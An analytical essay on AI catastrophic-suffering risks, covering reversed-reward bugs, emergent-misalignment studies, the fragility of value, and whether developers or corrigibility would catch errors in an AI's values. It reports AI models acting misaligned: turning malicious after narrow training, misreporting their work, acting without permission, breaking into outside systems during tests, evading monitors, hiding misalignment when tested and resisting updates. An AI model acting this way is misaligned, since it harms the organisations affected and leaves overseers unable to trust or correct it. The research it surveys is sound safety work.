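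A sceptical commenter replied that many organisations have careful developers, automated tests and sanity checks, but that each of these sometimes fails, and disasters happen when they all fail together. Another commenter expected the serious risks to begin during training, because that is when an AI learns most. They added that training will probably continue through the night, as it did at OpenAI, because computing power is expensive. They didn't think the researchers sleeping while GPT-2 trained was much evidence of how OpenAI would act in future, because leaving it unattended was reasonable when the risk was so low.

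Others doubted that a flipped sign could have such far-reaching effects. One participant in the original thread thought that an AI with a reversed reward could end up in control only if developers had no checksums, which are simple calculations that detect corrupted data. The participant also doubted that anyone would train a single network by trial and error and put it in charge of the economy. They expected many increasingly powerful systems to work together, in which case a sign error in one might have only local effects.

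A complicated AI also has many signs that could flip, and reversing most of them wouldn't reverse its values. In the related discussion, a commenter gave the example of a bonus for exploring new strategies. If that sign flipped, the AI would avoid trying anything new and would probably remain useless. If the error instead stopped the AI from updating its picture of human values, the AI might pursue a half-learned version of them, with a result closer to paperclips than to torture. The questioner replied that in GPT-2 the reward itself had flipped and everything else had kept working. That case shows that the dangerous kind of flip is possible, but we would need many more cases to know what share of sign errors are dangerous.

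Several participants favoured designs that would be safe even if the sign flipped, such as those that follow Yudkowsky's principle of separation.

### Is a one-in-a-million risk worth acting on?

The participant who had estimated 1 in 30,000 thought that even one in a million would be far too high for something this terrible. They thought it would justify giving the problem much more attention, though not giving up ordinary alignment research, and that the solution would take few resources. The researcher replied that nobody should act on a probability of one in a million if they had chosen it only because smaller numbers made them uncomfortable, and that doing so seemed to be a case of *Pascal's mugging*.

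Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in which a stranger claims to be God and threatens to torture an unimaginable number of people unless you hand over $5. You almost certainly don't believe the stranger, but if you decide by multiplying the harm by the probability that the threat is real, the stranger can always name a number of victims large enough to make paying look sensible. Most people think this reasoning is flawed, though they disagree about what the flaw is.

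The other participant agreed that discomfort with small numbers was a bad reason to act, but said they based their own estimate on the fact that a sign error had already happened at least once, in an important system at a major AI company. They expected that people would probably be more careful in future, but that this would reduce the probability by only a factor of ten or so.

The researcher said they would give the mugger's claim a probability of about one in a million too, and still wouldn't pay. To justify a lower number, they would have to be able to make a million similar statements and be wrong about only one, and few people are that accurate. On this view, "one in a million" may mean little more than "I am as sure as I can be", so it is a poor number to multiply by an enormous harm.

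A third person objected to the comparison. People refuse to pay a mugger partly because giving in to threats gives others a reason to make them, but this reason doesn't apply to a software bug, where nobody is making a threat. They suggested the name "finite Pascal's wager" instead, after Pascal's argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The researcher answered that they would also refuse to act on a tiny probability of heaven or hell, even though nobody was exploiting them.

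The third person's objection removes one reason for ignoring a small risk, but it doesn't establish how small a probability we should take seriously. The appeal to an actual event is stronger, because it distinguishes the bug from a stranger's unsupported claim. But the bug is evidence only that sign errors occur in real training runs. The researcher never disputed this and expected such errors to happen again, without a large impact on the world. The disagreement was about whether a sign error would go unnoticed until the AI was powerful, and the GPT-2 bug provides little evidence about that.

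They also disagreed about what prevention would involve, though neither side argued against checking for sign errors. The questioner thought an extra hour or so of checking the code might have caught OpenAI's bug. The researcher answered that other people would be writing the code for a powerful AI, and that trying to persuade them to worry about this risk would mostly make machine-learning researchers think concerns about AI were crazy. The researcher thought this would do more harm than good even if the risk was 1 in 30,000. The participant who had given that estimate conceded that the message would need to be subtle and respectable, but still thought the problem vastly easier to solve than alignment in general.

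### Emergent misalignment

The 2020 discussions were about faulty software. Since 2025, researchers have studied how a language model can become broadly malicious without a software bug. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on bad examples of one narrow kind starts to behave badly in unrelated situations as well. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

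In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced this at OpenAI and found that bad code wasn't necessary. They trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They then asked each model 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Every set of incorrect advice made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

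Models trained on subtly wrong advice became slightly more misaligned than models trained on obviously wrong advice, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because models trained on the obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which Wang and colleagues excluded as incoherent. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the effect doesn't depend on safety training.

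Wang and colleagues also rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for incorrect answers. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a full written example, but this training still caused significant misalignment in several areas. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes adopted another character, such as a "bad boy" persona. Wang and colleagues suggest that general misalignment is easy to produce because the model already contains a representation of it.

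They looked for this representation with a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's internal activity down into features, each corresponding to a direction in that activity. They compared 2.1 million features before and after training and picked the thousand whose activity had increased most. Then they strengthened each one and observed the model's behavior. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly, chiefly one they called the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad advice.

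Other groups have found similar directions. In a seminar talk, Soligo (2025) compared models trained on insecure code, bad medical advice and extreme sports. The directions that made them misaligned were very similar, and removing a single direction could re-align models trained on different data. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that researchers at Imperial College London found higher rates of misalignment from bad medical, financial and sports advice than from insecure code.

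Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined four models with public weights in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rate close to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains, domination and people using their power to do harm.

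The effect varies a great deal between models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and it was generally more severe in larger models. Llama-3.3-70B is well below that size, so the training data or the way of measuring misalignment must matter too. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment also varies between questions, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict which questions it would later answer badly.

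*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate of misalignment can also change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual test doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Researchers still disagree about what causes the misalignment. Some favor the persona explanation, some point to the intention that the training data implies, and others point to properties of the training process.

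### Are reversed values more probable than they seemed in 2020?

Emergent misalignment gives some reason to think an AI could pursue the reverse of what was intended. A checksum can detect a corrupted number in memory but not bad advice in a training set, and reviewers may miss advice that is subtly wrong. The persona research also weakens the argument that everything except one bit would have to be almost perfect for this to happen. A model trained on enough villain stories may already have a fairly detailed representation of malice, and a modest amount of further training can make it act maliciously without destroying its other abilities. If the effect is stronger in larger models, it may not disappear as AI improves.

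A villain from a story doesn't have the reverse of human values, though. It might want money or power and not care who gets hurt, whereas an AI with a truly reversed goal would search for the worst outcome it could bring about. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page that accompanies their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is good news that training a model to behave well in one respect can improve its behaviour in others. But they doubt that the model's internal "goodness" direction represents real goodness, because human values are complicated and many things resemble them without being the same. If they are right, pushing a model in the opposite direction wouldn't truly reverse human values either. The resulting model could still be cruel, which is partly why the Center on Long-Term Risk studies malicious personas.

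The experiments also used training data that few developers would choose. Researchers deliberately wrote thousands of bad answers or rewarded a model for being wrong. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, the amount of misalignment depended on the share of incorrect ones. Human-written text caused broad misalignment only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks didn't become broadly malicious, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. This last result is the most worrying of the three, because developers might cause it accidentally and deception makes other faults harder to find.

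So far, researchers have usually been able to prevent or undo the misalignment. After training GPT-4o on insecure code, Wang and colleagues needed only 200 harmless examples to suppress the misalignment completely. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models usually learn the narrow task before they become misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases, and the models kept more than 90% of their performance on the task. Steering doesn't always work as well. After researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty, it still gave misaligned answers 20.8% or 24.2% of the time, depending on the method. All these methods require someone who knows there is a problem and has control of the model.

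The toxic persona feature can help detect misalignment. It distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, and it sometimes revealed the effects of harmful training before the models' answers did. Researchers haven't shown that it would work on a much more capable AI that was trying to hide its aims.

A model that misbehaves inconsistently is less dangerous but harder to detect. The reversed GPT-2 wrote nothing but explicit text, so reading a single sample would have revealed the problem. If a model gives misaligned answers 40% of the time and someone checks ten independent answers, the chance of missing the problem is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If only 1% of its answers are misaligned, the chance is about 90%. But a model that misbehaves so rarely isn't steadily pursuing a reversed goal. To escape notice and still be as dangerous as the AI in SignFlip, a model would have to behave well until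 it had power and then pursue the reversed goal consistently. Emergent misalignment experiments haven't produced a model that does both.

How much the new research should change the 2020 estimates depends on how people arrived at them. Suppose the estimate of 1 in 30,000 came from a 1 in 10 chance that a powerful AI's goal is reversed and a 1 in 3,000 chance that this leads to catastrophe. Even if the new research showed that reversal was certain, the total would rise only tenfold, to 1 in 3,000. Someone who had put the chance of reversal at one in a million, because they were thinking only of cosmic rays and flipped bits, would have much more reason to change their estimate. But the people who gave numbers in 2020 already expected sign errors to recur, so for them the chance of noticing and correcting a reversal in time still matters most.

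## Is an error in an AI's values as likely to produce suffering as happiness?

An AI with a reversed goal causes suffering because it aims at it. Most other errors don't give an AI this aim, but there are three reasons to doubt that slightly wrong values would make minds happier than planned about as often as they would make them miserable. First, people try to bring about good futures and avoid bad ones, which should make happiness more likely. Second, a very good future may need many things to go right at once. Third, pain may be easier to produce than pleasure. The second and third reasons seem to make suffering more likely, though the second is much weaker evidence for this than it looks.

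### Does it matter who does the aiming?

A reader of Gloor's 2018 essay treated all its outcomes, good and bad, as roughly equally likely, for lack of better information. Gloor disagreed about the extremes and thought an extremely good outcome was much more likely than an extremely bad one, because a future civilisation would want to bring it about, while the worst outcomes would require things to go wrong in very specific ways. For moderately good and moderately bad outcomes, Gloor thought most views were defensible and equal odds were reasonable.

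This need not conflict with the essay itself, in which Gloor was pessimistic because far more distinct kinds of future contain astronomical suffering than count as paradise. The number of kinds doesn't determine their total probability. Suppose one kind of paradise has a 2% chance and a hundred kinds of dystopia have a 0.01% chance each. The total probability of dystopia is then only 1%, half that of paradise. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) gives an example of how effort can make a rare kind of outcome likely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because people design them to fly.

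Effort can make an unlikely outcome likely, whether the outcome is good or bad, so Gloor's argument depends on who controls the future and what they want. If a fully aligned AI is in control, it pursues what people want and the argument holds. If the AI has unrelated values, nobody is aiming at either happiness or suffering, and both extremes are improbable. That leaves mostly moderate outcomes, where Gloor accepts equal odds of happiness and suffering. If the AI has a reversed goal, the argument works in the opposite direction, because a powerful AI would deliberately bring about an outcome that requires a hundred specific things to go wrong and would hardly ever happen by accident.

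Gloor was also comparing all possible futures, including those with a fully aligned AI, which probably account for most of the chance of an extremely good outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full alignment and a near miss each have a 10% chance. Half of the fully aligned AIs produce an extremely good future, while 1% of near misses turn out extremely well and 1% extremely badly. An extremely good future then has a 5.1% chance and an extremely bad one a 0.1% chance, so the good extreme is 51 times as likely. But given a near miss, the two are equally likely. So even if Gloor is right about the future in general, we can't infer much about near misses from that.

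People's intentions still have some influence in a near miss, because the AI aims at something close to what they wanted. If its idea of happiness is only a little off, the minds it creates may be a little less happy than intended. But an AI that pursues its target with great power could achieve it without producing real happiness. Suppose it judges happiness by what minds report feeling. It could then build minds that report joy whatever they feel, and nothing in its goal would favour pleasant feelings over unpleasant ones. Suffering and happiness are closer to equally likely in this case than after a small error.

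Aiming at happiness can also attract threats. In a comment on Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), a reader argued that pleasure and pain on a cosmic scale would probably occur in the same futures, because groups that want to fill space with pleasure invite extortion, and if nobody powerful cares about feelings, nobody powerful has a reason to produce either. Another reader asked whether such threats would be more common than promises of great pleasure, which could also be used to bargain.

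MacAskill and Moorhouse consider threats a serious problem for futures in which groups with different values trade. They calculate that devoting 1% of all resources to carrying out the worst possible threats would reduce the value of the future by only two percentage points, if happiness and suffering count equally. Such a future could be almost ideal overall and still contain astronomical suffering.

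### If a good future is fragile, is a failed one full of suffering?

Some people think the value of the future is *fragile*, meaning that a very good future depends on many conditions and that missing any one of them would lose most of the value. The conditions might include that a great many minds exist, that they can feel, that any feelings they have are good, and that they have freedom, friendship and knowledge. Suppose there are ten such conditions and an AI has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all ten is

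0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

or about 35%. There is a 65% chance that it misses at least one, even though it gets each one right nine times out of ten. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With a 99% chance for each condition, the AI would meet all ten about 90% of the time. The chance would also be higher than 35% if an AI that understood people well enough to meet one condition usually met the others too.

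If the conditions are independent and the AI has a 90% chance of meeting each, it will probably lose most of the value. But most of the ten ways to fail don't make anyone suffer. If the AI creates hardly any minds, or minds that can't feel, there is almost nobody to suffer. If it forgets about freedom, the minds may still be happy. To cause astronomical suffering, it has to create a great many minds and make them able to feel, but fail to make their feelings good. With the same numbers, the chance of that is

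0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08,

or about 8%. Even this is too high as an estimate of great suffering, because minds whose feelings aren't good may feel neutral or only slightly bad. The same assumptions therefore give a 65% chance of losing most of the value and at most an 8% chance of astronomical suffering.

The fragility of value shows that an error in an AI's values is more likely to make the future worse than intended than to make it better. If the intended goal is the best possible one, no error can improve on it. But the best possible future is so much better than extinction that an error could destroy nearly all of its value and still leave a good future.

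MacAskill and Moorhouse give the most developed recent version of the argument. They call a future *mostly great* if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could realistically achieve, and conclude that such futures are a narrow target. One of their examples is a universe of "happiness machines" that are always in bliss but have no meaningful freedom or growth. This might be close to ideal if only feelings matter, but it could lack almost everything worth having if knowledge, friendship and beauty matter too. Another example is an ideal society that settles only the Milky Way. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to resources, this society has one 20-billionth of the value it could have had, even if nobody in it suffers.

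A future can also keep nearly all its value and still contain astronomical suffering, as in Althaus and Gloor's example of an s-risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a civilisation that fills 10²² star systems and uses one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things. That share equals the resources of one star system, which could hold 10²⁵ miserable minds by an estimate that Sotala and Gloor cite.

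### How does *Better Futures* treat futures worse than extinction?

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate fragility with a simple model, in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but every extra factor halves the average product. With five factors, the average product is about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures have a value below 0.034. One very low factor can ruin an otherwise excellent future. In one of their examples, six factors have an average of 0.78 but a product of only 0.021, because one of them is 0.03.

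In this model, extinction has a value of zero. Multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 never gives a negative result, so the model can't represent a future worse than extinction. It therefore can't be used to argue that mass suffering is either likely or unlikely.

Suppose the value of a future is the number of minds, times their capacity to feel, times the quality of their feelings. The first two factors are scored from 0 to 1, and quality runs from −1 for agony to 1 for bliss. A near miss might score 0.9 for the number of minds, 0.9 for their capacity to feel and −0.5 for quality, which gives about −0.4. An AI with unrelated values might score 0.01, 0.1 and −0.5, which gives −0.0005. The feelings are equally bad in both cases, but the near miss is about 800 times worse because the AI got the other two factors nearly right. These numbers are invented, and the model doesn't show how often the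 quality of the feelings would be negative.

MacAskill explicitly leaves this question aside. The series is mainly about making good futures better, though he wants people to take s-risks seriously and accepts that preventing them could be the top priority for someone with different values. He suspects that work on making good futures better usually matters more, even though he would give suffering roughly four to ten times the weight of happiness. One reason is that he expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. This fits Gloor's argument about intentions, but MacAskill doesn't estimate how often either would happen. He also thinks it is hard to find practical ways to reduce s-risks.

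The mathematical model in Forethought's *Supplement* to the series allows negative futures but averages them with positive ones. The *Supplement* estimates the value of the future as S × F, where S is the chance of avoiding a future of almost no value this century and F is the average value of the remaining futures. A future has "almost no value" if it is within 0.1 percentage points of zero on a scale where the best realistic future scores 100%. A hellish future is far below zero, so it is among the remaining futures and lowers F. The *Supplement* assumes that F is positive.

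MacAskill puts F at 5–10%. An F of 6% could mean a 6% chance of the best future and a 94% chance of futures that add nothing to the average. It could also mean a 10% chance of the best future, a 4% chance of one as bad as the best is good, and an 86% chance of futures that add nothing. The average is the same, but only the second case includes a large risk of terrible suffering. *The case for trying to make good futures better* uses a simpler model, in which every surviving future that isn't close to the best has 1% of the best one's value. This model is useful for showing how much value people could miss, but it again assumes that failed futures are slightly good.

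### Do pleasure and pain cost the same to produce?

An AI that controlled a galaxy could arrange matter to produce feelings. Shulman calls matter that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy *hedonium*, and matter that does the same for pain *dolorium*. A civilisation that devoted even a modest share of its resources to either would produce far more pleasure or pain than all the animals on Earth. The overall balance of pleasure and pain would then depend on how much hedonium and dolorium it made and how efficient each was.

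Shulman expects that, by default, a unit of energy can produce as much pleasure as pain. Whatever a mind needs to feel pain, such as memory or a connection to its decisions, would also seem necessary for pleasure. If the two are equally efficient, a civilisation that used ten times as much energy on hedonium as on dolorium would produce ten times as much pleasure as pain. Shulman concludes that even weak benevolence could lead to a good balance of pleasure over pain. If pain took only a tenth as much energy to produce as pleasure, the same civilisation would produce equal amounts of both.

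Human experience suggests that pain is stronger than pleasure. Tomasik observes in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* (Reducing Suffering) that most people wouldn't accept torture in exchange for any emotional experience of the same length. Shulman attributes this to evolution. A fatal injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring, while mating once gives it only a chance of a few more, so natural selection would tend to make injury more painful than mating is pleasurable. Someone designing hedonium wouldn't have to balance an animal's motives this way and could make pleasure as intense as possible.

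Gloor suggests another evolutionary explanation. An animal that could easily give itself extreme pleasure might do nothing else, so natural selection would have favored animals that couldn't easily reach it. Selection against easily reached extreme pain would have been weaker, since animals don't seek pain for its own sake. If this is right, the rarity of extreme pleasure in animals doesn't show that such pleasure would be hard to engineer. Gloor considers the matter unsettled, because suffering and happiness could also differ inherently.

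In a comment on Shulman's post, the writer Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so there may also be more ways to be in pain than to feel pleasure. Shulman replied that evolution linked pain to damage because the link was useful to animals, and that designers of artificial minds needn't copy it. Gwern answered that this might work for minds cut off from the world. But if minds care about what is really happening around them and have accurate information, he argued, making them happy means putting their world in order, which takes more effort than leaving it in disorder.

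A different criticism is that the comparison may not mean anything. Knutsson (2017) gives the example of comparing how much fear and how much pride a machine could produce per unit of energy. This would require defining one unit of fear and one unit of pride, and Knutsson thinks pleasure and pain have the same problem. One proposal is to count the smallest differences that a person can notice, but it is unclear how this would apply to a fish, let alone to a machine built to produce as many such differences as possible. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends the opposing view that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension. Even if that is true, the two sides might not extend equally far or take the same energy to produce.

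Knutsson also points out that H and D measure efficiency, not intensity. The most efficient way to produce a large total of pleasure might be to create many mildly happy minds, while pain could still reach greater extremes. And even if hedonium and dolorium used the same energy once they were running, dolorium might be easier to invent or build. For accidents, this difference matters more than energy use, because an AI that makes a mistake hasn't chosen the most efficient way to produce pain.

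Magnus Vinding goes further in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* (2022) and doubts that pleasure is a true opposite of pain. Vinding accepts that avoiding the worst events probably mattered more for our ancestors' reproduction than attaining the best ones. But perhaps animals act mainly to relieve cravings and discomfort, and the best state a mind can be in is one with nothing left to relieve. In that case, no pleasure could match the worst suffering, even with better engineering. Vinding cites people who have had unusually blissful experiences and still hold this view, but other people's experiences support the opposite view, so such reports can't settle the question.

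Vinding's point about competition doesn't depend on this theory of pleasure. If intense suffering has motivated animals effectively, it might also motivate artificial minds that compete for resources. Shulman's argument applies better to minds designed to feel good than to minds shaped by competition or copied from animals. Even for designed minds, the evolutionary explanation removes only one reason to think pain is stronger and doesn't prove that pain and pleasure are equally strong, which remains a default assumption.

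### Which errors tilt towards suffering?

If an AI has a reversed goal, the difference between the resources needed to produce pain and pleasure affects only how bad the outcome is. The AI can produce about as much pain as an aligned AI could have produced pleasure if both take the same resources, and more if pain takes fewer.

The fragility of value thesis best describes near misses in which an AI's values omit something valuable, such as freedom or variety. The future may then lose most of its value, but the AI would still try to make the minds in it happy and may succeed. Treating every such error as a risk of astronomical suffering would therefore greatly overstate the danger.

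If the AI overlooks some minds, nobody will be trying to protect them. For example, an AI that simulates wild nature for its beauty would copy animals in which pain may already be stronger than pleasure. Whether digital workers would suffer depends largely on whether a mind can be motivated by different degrees of happiness alone. In *Why Organisms Feel Both Suffering and Happiness*, published on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik is unsure whether this is possible, and thinks that even if it is, our robot descendants probably won't care enough to build minds that way.

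Tomasik's MisconfiguredMinds example is the hardest to judge. The AI is trying to make happy minds, which makes happiness more likely. But if it starts from the human brain and gets some details wrong, the minds may inherit our capacity for severe pain, and there may be more ways for such a brain to go wrong than to work well. If it designs minds from scratch, Shulman's reasons for expecting happiness and suffering to take equal resources to produce are stronger, and a small error is more likely to leave the minds less happy than to make them miserable.

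## Would errors in an AI's values be noticed and corrected?

The earlier figure of one in a thousand for an s-risk caused by a near miss was invented, and it assumed a 50% chance that nobody corrects the error before lock-in. The total would be one in 50,000 if that chance were 1%, and about one in 560 if it were 90%. Developers might find the error by testing the AI, the AI might help them fix it, or later generations might realise that the values they inherited were mistaken.

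### What developers find

In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. A Wall Street Journal article, carried by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a new model over safety. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing long tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, 2026).

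OpenAI found these faults before any customer used the model, and it cancelled a launch because of them. But tests can reveal both kinds of fault. A tester can compare a model's account of its work with the log of what it did. Nobody can run a similar check on a model's idea of a happy mind, because no model has yet had the chance to create minds.

Developers have also missed misbehavior by their AIs. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Australian government and the United Nations later discovered that OpenAI's agents had used similar methods on their websites. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer, restarting one of them on 28 August under stricter requirements. It also introduced an alignment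 evaluation that can block a model from being used within the company.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

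The search worked, but seven months late. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, describes another case, in which Anthropic overlooked a gap in one of its safety filters for eleven months. Delays like these matter little while people can still retrain a model or switch it off, but they would be serious if an AI could lock in its goals in the meantime.

### Obvious and subtle errors

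Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the way the current models were trained, and an assessment of their alignment. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise that they are being tested more often than it believes, and that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

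Nikola Jurkovic, Tim Hua and Beth Barnes reviewed this argument for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They found that the report could not confidently rule out misalignment. Their review was relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

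It can also be hard to tell when models have become capable enough to be more dangerous. In November, with much more access to Anthropic's data, METR published a review of the report's section on automated research and development. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

An invented example shows why a passed test says less about subtle errors. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has an obvious error, and tests catch 99% of obvious errors and never raise a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance of such an error falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance of a subtle error, of which the tests catch only 30%. After a pass, that chance is still

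0.07 / (0.07 + 0.90) ≈ 7.2%.

Testers would probably notice a reversed goal, at least in an AI that is still too weak to hide it, but they could miss a slightly wrong idea of happiness. Errors that the testers share are even harder to catch. If a company's staff don't think insect-like digital minds can suffer, they won't test whether a model cares about them, and a model that doesn't care will pass. Anthropic has made the general point about its own field, writing that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (quoted in Caroline Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, 2026).

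Detection may also get harder. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), by a researcher at Anthropic, points out that the misaligned models found so far have been easy to catch because they write out their bad intentions in their reasoning and don't hide them well. The researcher expects this to change, partly because models are getting better at recognising tests. Models may also start to imitate subtler characters. A weak model can convincingly imitate only the crude villains of science fiction, but a very capable one could act as it thinks a real misaligned superintelligence would, which includes hiding its misalignment.

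A model's behavior can improve while people become less able to confirm the improvement. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than an earlier model to respect safety restrictions, but that its written reasoning was harder to monitor. In adversarial tests, it could sometimes evade the monitors.

The Anthropic researcher places some hope in *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside a network. A more capable model can get better at acting aligned during a test, but not obviously at doing so without thinking about the test. The persona features that Wang and colleagues found are an early interpretability tool.

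Someone also has to act on the test results. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and said that AI companies aren't being nearly careful enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the statement in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026), thinks rules are of little use at a company whose staff don't believe in the rules' purpose, because people determined to get around them will. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against the most pessimistic version of this view, but it is only one decision, and it concerned a public release rather than the company's own use of the model.

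### Would the AI help?

*Corrigibility* is an AI's willingness to be corrected. Christiano uses the word broadly in *Corrigibility* (2017). In his sense, a corrigible AI lets people switch it off and also helps them work out whether they built the right system, fix their mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and keep control of their resources.

Christiano's central claim is that an AI that is corrigible enough will tend to become more so. Most AIs that design a successor would give it their own values, including any flaws. A corrigible AI would instead want its successor to share the values of the people overseeing it. Even if it has only a rough idea of those values, it can tell that its overseers would want that idea to improve. Errors would therefore shrink from one generation to the next. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction", because AIs with a wide range of initial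 flaws would all move towards an acceptable result, like water running to the bottom of a basin.

If this is right, the fragility of value is much less frightening, because developers would only have to get enough of human values right for the AI to want their help with the rest.

Whether errors in an AI's values would be corrected depends on how large they are at the start. Suppose an AI's values are 20% away from its overseers' on an imaginary scale, and each generation halves the gap. After five generations, the gap is about 0.6%. But suppose an AI stops accepting correction if the gap is above 30%, and the gap then grows by half each generation. An AI that starts 40% away will be 90% away after two generations. Nobody knows how large the gap can be before correction fails, or whether a single number could describe that limit.

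An AI could also start in the basin and leave it. Christiano accepts that some small changes to an AI would destroy its corrigibility, and thinks the task is to design systems in which such changes are unlikely. If each generation had a 1% chance of such a change, the chance of at least one in 50 generations would be about 39%. A commenter on LessWrong compared a corrigible AI to a space probe that accepts new software by radio. Engineers on the ground can fix almost any mistake they upload, except one that stops the probe from receiving new software.

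Whether a near miss would be corrected depends heavily on why the AI accepts correction. Christiano describes an AI that follows its overseers' short-term preferences, including their preference that it switch off when they press the off button. Another AI might accept correction only because it shares its overseers' long-term goals and expects their advice to serve those goals. Christiano warns that even a slight difference in values would then make the AI and its overseers adversaries. This could happen with the AI in Tomasik's MisconfiguredMinds example, since by its own standard it is filling the universe with happy creatures and the people who try to stop it are trying to prevent an enormous amount of happiness.

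Developers would therefore have to make corrigibility independent of the rest of the AI's values. Christiano thinks corrigibility should be fairly easy to learn, because an AI needs to know very little about people to predict that they want the off button to work and don't want anyone to lie to them. More capable AIs should predict this even better.

Yudkowsky doubts that learned corrigibility is safe. An AI might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then reconsider corrigibility once it is more intelligent and behave in ways nobody foresaw. He would rely on corrigibility only if it were simple enough for people to write down formally and check. Christiano replies that the AI wouldn't hold corrigibility as a principle to reconsider, because it would be part of how the AI reasons. But he grants that anything an AI learns from examples can fail in unfamiliar situations,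 and that learned corrigibility doesn't protect against such failures.

### Formal versions of corrigibility

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) is an attempt at the formal version that Yudkowsky asks for. It proposes a way to turn a goal into a corrigible one without making the AI worse at its task. An AI normally has a reason to resist an update if it expects to score 10 points with its present goal and only 6 after the change. Under the proposal, the AI predicts how much it would score if it could prevent the update without any penalty, and it receives a reward based on this prediction if it accepts the update, so it has nothing to gain by resisting. The method can also cover new AIs that the first one builds. In two experiments in *gridworlds*, simple simulated environments made of squares, AIs learned these goals and behaved as intended.

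Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead gives an AI five separate goals: deferring to people, keeping the off switch available to them, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and, with the least weight, doing its task. The weights are so far apart that no amount of success at the task can make up for disabling the switch. Nayebi proves that such an AI is corrigible in the *off-switch game*, a standard mathematical model of an AI and a person who may want to turn it off, even if neither has complete information.

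Both results answer the objection that corrigibility is incoherent or must make an AI useless. Neither shows how to give these goals to a large language model, whose goals emerge from training and may not be the ones its developers tried to teach. If the model has only learned to look deferential, a proof about an AI that puts deference first doesn't apply to it.

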